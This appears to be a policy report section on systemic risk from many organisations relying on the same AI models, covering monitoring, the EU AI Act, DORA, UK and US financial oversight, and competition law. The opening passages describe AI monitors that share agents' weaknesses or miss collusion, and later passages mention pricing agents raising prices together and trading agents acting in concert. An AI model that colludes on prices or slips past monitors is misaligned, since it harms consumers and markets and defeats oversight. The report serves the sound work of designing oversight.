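People can't read every message that thousands of agents exchange, so AI models will do much of the monitoring, and they may share the agents' weaknesses. They may also rely on clues that are missing in practice. In *ReguSim*, a simulation of trading under regulation, language models that looked for misconduct relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing the names lowered their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points. A simple detector trained on labelled examples did better than the language models.

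Reading an agent's stated reasoning is not enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive*, a study of pricing agents, found that the model whose stated reasoning most accurately reflected its decisions still charged more than the competitive price. A monitor that checked only whether the reasoning was accurate would not have flagged that model.

Ren and colleagues want monitors to work from records that agents cannot change, such as brokers' confirmations. In their design, ordinary software keeps the records and replays decisions, an AI model looks for problems, and a person signs off the findings. If an agent's own count was 3,000 shares and the broker's statement showed 2,800, the mismatch would reveal the error whichever model was checking.

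Supervisors can test a monitor by planting known faults. Suppose a monitor catches 45 of 50 errors that engineers wrote by hand, but only 20 of 50 taken from the agents' own past failures. The combined rate of 65% would hide the most important weakness, which is that the monitor misses 60% of the mistakes the agents actually make. Supervisors need to repeat the test whenever the monitor or the agents change models, since a monitor that was independent last year may now run on the same model as the agents it watches.

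## Which authorities can assess more than one model at a time?

Financial authorities can assess a whole system, but they don't directly supervise most of the companies that develop foundation models. AI laws apply to those companies but usually examine one model or one developer at a time. None of the regimes below requires anyone to measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

| Regime | What it examines | Information it can demand | What it can order |
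|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One general-purpose model | Documents from the provider and access to the model | Fixes, limits on sale, a recall or a fine |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | One very large platform or search engine | Risk assessments, documents and data from the company | Fixes or a fine |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | One critical technology supplier to finance | Financial firms' registers of contracts, and documents from the supplier | Recommendations to the supplier; as a last resort, national authorities can make firms stop using it |
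| UK critical third parties regime | One supplier's most important services to finance | Incident reports, test results and self-assessments | Compliance with rules and directions |
| UK Financial Policy Committee | The British financial system | Data that the Bank of England and the FCA collect | A few measures, such as extra bank capital; otherwise it recommends |
| European Systemic Risk Board | The EU's financial system | Data from EU and national authorities | Nothing binding; it issues warnings and recommendations |
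| Financial Stability Board | The global financial system | What its members agree to share | Nothing binding |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that developers build on it.

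The third part of the definition covers a simple monoculture, but the definition fits poorly when ten different triage models all miss the same disease, because no single model is the source of that risk.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore fall just under the threshold if it were trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations) and just over it if it were trained on 17 trillion, though the two versions would probably be about equally capable. The number of training calculations also doesn't depend on whether one hospital uses the model or a thousand do.

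The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This is the closest the Act comes to measuring how many organisations depend on a model, but this count doesn't distinguish a hospital that uses the model for triage from one that uses it to write newsletters.

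Providers of designated models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted by July 2025, explains how. Providers that sign and follow the Code are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The Code specifies four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

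The Code lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. A provider can test for this by running its model alongside others, but it may not know which other companies' agents its customers will connect to the model. The Code also leaves each provider to assess its own model, so ten providers could all follow it without finding out whether their models fail on the same cases.

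The Commission is in a better position to compare models because the Act lets it evaluate them to investigate systemic risks. It could give several providers' models the same questions and calculate the correlation between their errors, but the Act doesn't require such a comparison.

### The dispute over the definition

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. They consider three readings of the word "specific" in the Act. On the strictest, a risk counts only if older models don't pose the same type of risk. This would exclude almost every risk, since older models can also assist with disinformation or cyberattacks. On the most lenient, the risk only has to come from abilities that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if other models have them too. They would prefer a lenient reading, but conclude that the Act requires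 the third, intermediate one, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models.

That reading has odd results. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated (gave false or misleading outputs) 40% of the time, compared with 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. Because the better model hallucinated less often, hallucinations are hard to classify as a risk specific to advanced models. But if ten times as many people used the better model, it would produce about seven times as many hallucinations in total. Hacker and colleagues see only limited grounds on which the Act could treat this as a systemic risk, for example if people are more likely to believe a better model's mistakes.

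When stronger models appear, an older one may no longer count as one of the most advanced, even if just as many organisations still depend on it. The compute threshold limits this problem in practice, because a model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train stays above the threshold unless the Commission raises it.

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. These services must assess risks involving illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harms to, for example, children and public health. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA doesn't require an effect on the EU market, which is hard to demonstrate for some harms to people's rights.

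The argument is convincing about which harms count, but less convincing about groups of models. Assessments under the DSA also cover one company's service at a time. Suppose four shopping sites, each with 40 million monthly users in the EU, rely on the same model to detect fraud. A faulty update could affect up to 160 million customers, but none of the four sites is large enough for the DSA's systemic-risk rules to apply. The DSA covers AI only where a platform or search engine uses it.

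A recital in the AI Act presumes that a very large platform's risk work under the DSA is enough for an AI model built into the platform, unless significant risks remain that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues say this can work only if the platform and the model are assessed together. For instance, the provider of a search engine with a built-in chatbot would have to consider both how often the chatbot is wrong and how search spreads its errors. Such an assessment would cover interacting systems, but only those within one company's service.

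There is still a good case for duties on individual models, and Hacker and colleagues accept much of it. A fixed threshold gives companies a clear rule, spares small firms the cost of compliance and lets regulators concentrate on the likeliest sources of harm. They want the Act to present its thresholds as practical choices about whom to regulate, without implying that other models can't cause systemic risk. Duties on individual models also make sense because only the provider can correct a fault in a shared model for everyone at once, while ten hospitals using that model could prepare for the fault but not repair it.

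### Incidents with more than one cause

Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident. They wanted the guidelines, then due to take effect in August 2026, to recognise harm from interactions between systems and harm that builds up over several events. They also wanted whistleblowers, researchers and users to be able to report incidents. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

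Their examples include the 2010 flash crash, which briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, and pricing algorithms that raised German fuel prices by reacting to one another. But neither share trading nor fuel pricing is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so better guidelines would not bring such cases into the reporting system. The proposal would help more with listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. If each report named the other AI systems involved, an authority could begin to trace how faults pass between them.

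### A register of suppliers

DORA comes closer to providing the information needed to assess dependence. It requires every financial firm in the EU to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors and how easily the firm could replace the supplier. The EU's authorities for banking, insurance and markets combine the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on.

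This is like collecting all ten hospitals' contracts and finding that seven rely on vendor A. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the three large cloud companies and London Stock Exchange Group among them. None of the 19 was a specialist developer of foundation models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

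The registers may still miss shared models. An entry for cloud software from Google, for example, need not identify the model the software uses. Once a supplier is on the list, the authorities examine how well it manages technology risks, which helps prevent outages, but they don't test whether its model gives the same wrong answers as a rival's.

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the EU's whole financial system. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, by the Board's scientific advisers Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), ranks the features of AI that could worsen existing financial risks. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by the concentration of providers and the similarity of models. The ranking is the advisers' judgement, and the paper does not estimate how much each feature adds to the risk.

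AI technology is outside financial supervisors' remit. A supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model but usually can't tell the developer how to train it. Current AI rules focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, so they may not do enough to address systemic risk.

Most of their proposals therefore use tools that financial authorities already have. They suggest adjusting how much capital and easily sold assets firms must hold, strengthening the mechanisms that halt trading, and changing the terms on which central banks lend in a crisis. They also propose labels for financial products that use AI.

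Another proposal would require AI providers and users to bear an appropriate share of the risk, which could correct the underspending on prevention that Nagaraj and Lee's theory predicts. Cecchetti and colleagues say all the proposals need further analysis. Their report is advice, and the Board itself can only issue warnings and recommendations.

### The Bank of England's position

The Financial Policy Committee is the part of the Bank of England responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says the committee's job includes "taking action to remove or reduce systemic risks". The committee can direct regulators to use a few specific tools, which mainly concern bank capital and mortgage lending and none of which concerns AI. It can make recommendations on other matters.

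In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee chose four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, operational risks from AI providers, and cyberattacks. A year later, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk. She warned that the risk could grow quickly, and said the Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

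In July the committee was more concerned. According to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026), the Bank warned that rapid advances in AI had raised risks to financial stability, amid worries about cyberattacks and high share prices. It also thought that several problems had become more likely to occur at once.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the committee also discussed groups of agents. It wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections across the financial system.

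Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. One of the committee's concerns is that agents could move deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators have little time to react.

For example, suppose 50,000 customers of a small bank each let an agent move £20,000 of savings whenever it finds a better or safer account. If all the agents react to the same bad news, £1 billion could leave before the bank's managers have met. Every agent would have done what its customer wanted, so testing any one of them would reveal no fault. The committee also identified unresolved questions about who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Firms will need to establish which system started a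 transaction, for whom, and with what authority, and a supervisor would need the same information to reconstruct a bank run.

In her letter, Breeden rejects the Treasury Committee's accusation that the authorities were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Her evidence includes the regular survey of firms, the AI Consortium, work with the UK's AI Security Institute on frontier agents, and a model agreement that divides security duties between AI providers and financial firms. The Bank has been gathering information, but it has kept its technology-neutral approach to regulation. Most of the rules it applies to AI concern how each firm manages its own models.

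The Bank's AI scenario analysis, which will feed into its wider stress tests, considers possible effects of AI on the economy and financial markets. The Bank is also adding AI scenarios to tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and outages. The scenario analysis could show, for example, whether banks would survive a collapse in AI companies' share prices, but not by itself whether the banks' own agents would all sell in response, a question closer to the subject of Project Logos.

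### A switch for the whole market

On 30 June 2026 Breeden warned that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding to one signal in the same way, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. Her suggested remedies include a market-wide circuit breaker, which would stop trading long enough for people to intervene. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, also said that agents might collude, or threaten the supply of traders willing to buy and sell at all times, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

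American stock exchanges already have market-wide circuit breakers. Trading normally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% during the day, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Circuit breakers are easy to apply because they work without anyone having to identify which trades came from AI.

Agents alone might rarely trigger a threshold of that size. Even with 15% of the market, the agents in Kohli's simulation caused extreme falls of only about 2.2%. An American-style breaker would therefore trip only when the agents' selling added to a large fall from other causes. It would also stop human traders who might have bought at the lower price. Kohli's breaker avoids this by restricting only the agents' trades, but brokers would have to identify those trades reliably.

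### Britain's critical third parties

Britain can also supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury designates a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. It usually acts on the regulators' recommendation but can act without one, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and the FCA then jointly oversee the company's systemic services.

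On 13 July 2026, the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The government expects the total to remain small, although the law sets no limit.

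The regulators can require these companies to run scenario tests, assess themselves, undergo reviews by outside experts, and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The companies must also follow rules on managing their own supply chains, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. These rules could help uncover hidden dependence, such as two of the companies relying on the same data centre.

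In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The government has designated the major cloud providers, but none of the nine companies on its list is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft are on the list and supply AI models, often through their cloud services, but oversight covers only specific systemic services, which may not include their models. According to Breeden's letter, an AI provider could be designated if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten stability.

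That test suits outages better than shared mistakes. BlackRock's Aladdin software, for example, helps many financial institutions manage their investments. The regime gives regulators a way to check that the software keeps running. If it kept running but led all its users to sell the same bonds, it would be less clear that anything had failed. If two suppliers' models made the same mistake, regulators would have to compare the models, which they would not do by inspecting each supplier separately.

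British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Banks and other firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

### International standards

The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, but it can't make binding rules. In June 2026 it called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Business Quarter reports that the board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management.

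These practices are mainly tasks for individual institutions. Ten banks could each test the same model carefully, appoint a responsible manager and prepare for incidents, and still make the same mistake on the same day. The practices would make each bank better prepared, and good incident records would later help a supervisor compare banks. The Board's 2025 work on indicators, such as the number of institutions that use each model, comes closer to assessing the group.

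### The United States

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described the same problem on 16 November 2026. He warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs and was concerned about traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

In the US, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which includes the heads of the main financial regulators, monitors risks to the whole financial system. Its research office can demand data from financial companies. The Council can also place a large financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. An AI developer that sells models to banks would not normally meet that threshold.

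Congress is considering three proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference | Main unit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The developer and its models |
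| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | The developer and its models |

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest beyond the developer, because it would make developers liable for harm to outsiders. That liability could encourage developers to test how their agents behave among other companies' agents. But if two developers' agents caused a loss together, by reacting to each other's trades, for example, a court would still have to decide how much each developer owed.

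A single regulator that evaluated every frontier model would hold much of the information needed to compare them. It could ask all the models the same questions and publish the correlation between their errors. Approving each model separately would not reveal this correlation, because a model can be safe enough to release and still make the same mistakes as models already in use.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and also applies to each company separately. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired by several of the companies might notice a weakness they share, but its contracts could prevent it from telling one company what it found at another.

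### Who would notice the ten hospitals?

Outside finance, it is harder to find an authority responsible for assessing a group of models as a whole. Suppose the ten hospitals are in an EU country and use the same triage product. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the product's provider must meet safety requirements and report serious incidents to a national authority. That authority could discover the shared fault by comparing ten reports. But if the fault is subtle, the hospitals may all miss it, and the authority would have no reports to compare.

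A health ministry could ask every hospital which model it uses, much as DORA does for financial firms. It could also require a drill in which all ten hospitals lose their model on the same day. Neither step would need new technology, but someone would need the legal power to demand the information and a reason to treat the hospitals as one system. Researchers, not a regulator, made the comparison among pymetrics' customers.

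Dividing the work by sector also leaves gaps between sectors. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of a failure in an AI system that runs an electricity grid or telephone network. The failure could stop digital payments and quickly become a financial crisis, but the financial supervisor would have no authority over that system.

### Data that can't easily cross borders

The same cloud companies appear on the EU and British lists of critical suppliers, but each set of authorities collects data mainly from its own financial firms. Suppose a model provider serves three large banks in each of four countries. An outage would affect twelve banks, but each national supervisor would count only three. To count all twelve, the supervisors would have to record models in the same way and exchange information that the law often requires them to keep confidential.

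Bloomberg's European director told Financial News that "a coherent global approach will be key" to overseeing critical suppliers. A company that faces several sets of tests has an interest in making them uniform, but supervisors would also benefit because they could combine the results. They could start by sharing only the names of the models that support critical services and the number of large firms that use each.

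### Competition law

Competition law is another obstacle for firms that want to cooperate. In the EU, Britain and the US, it restricts agreements between rivals and some exchanges of sensitive information. If two funds compared their agents' selling rules to check that they differed, each would learn when the other was likely to sell. If ten private hospitals agreed that three of them would leave vendor A, the vendor might complain of a boycott.

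The risk is smaller when a regulator collects the information and publishes only totals. Kohli's method for adding up trades without revealing them would suit this purpose. A regulator could also test the models itself and tell each firm only how similar its model is to the market average. Firms would then not have to show each other anything, but they might still need legal advice before acting together on the results.

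Competition law may also not cover agents that cooperate with each other. The main rules against cartels apply only when companies have some kind of agreement or coordination, so they may not apply to pricing agents that learn to keep prices high only by reacting to one another, as the dispute over German fuel prices illustrates.

Competition authorities have an advantage over most AI regulators because they routinely study whole markets. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can open a market investigation, demand information from all the main companies and order changes even if none of them has broken the law. It could use such an investigation to find out how many products depend on each foundation model. But it would have to show harm to competition before ordering a remedy, and it might find none in a market with five competing providers, even if all five models made the same mistakes.
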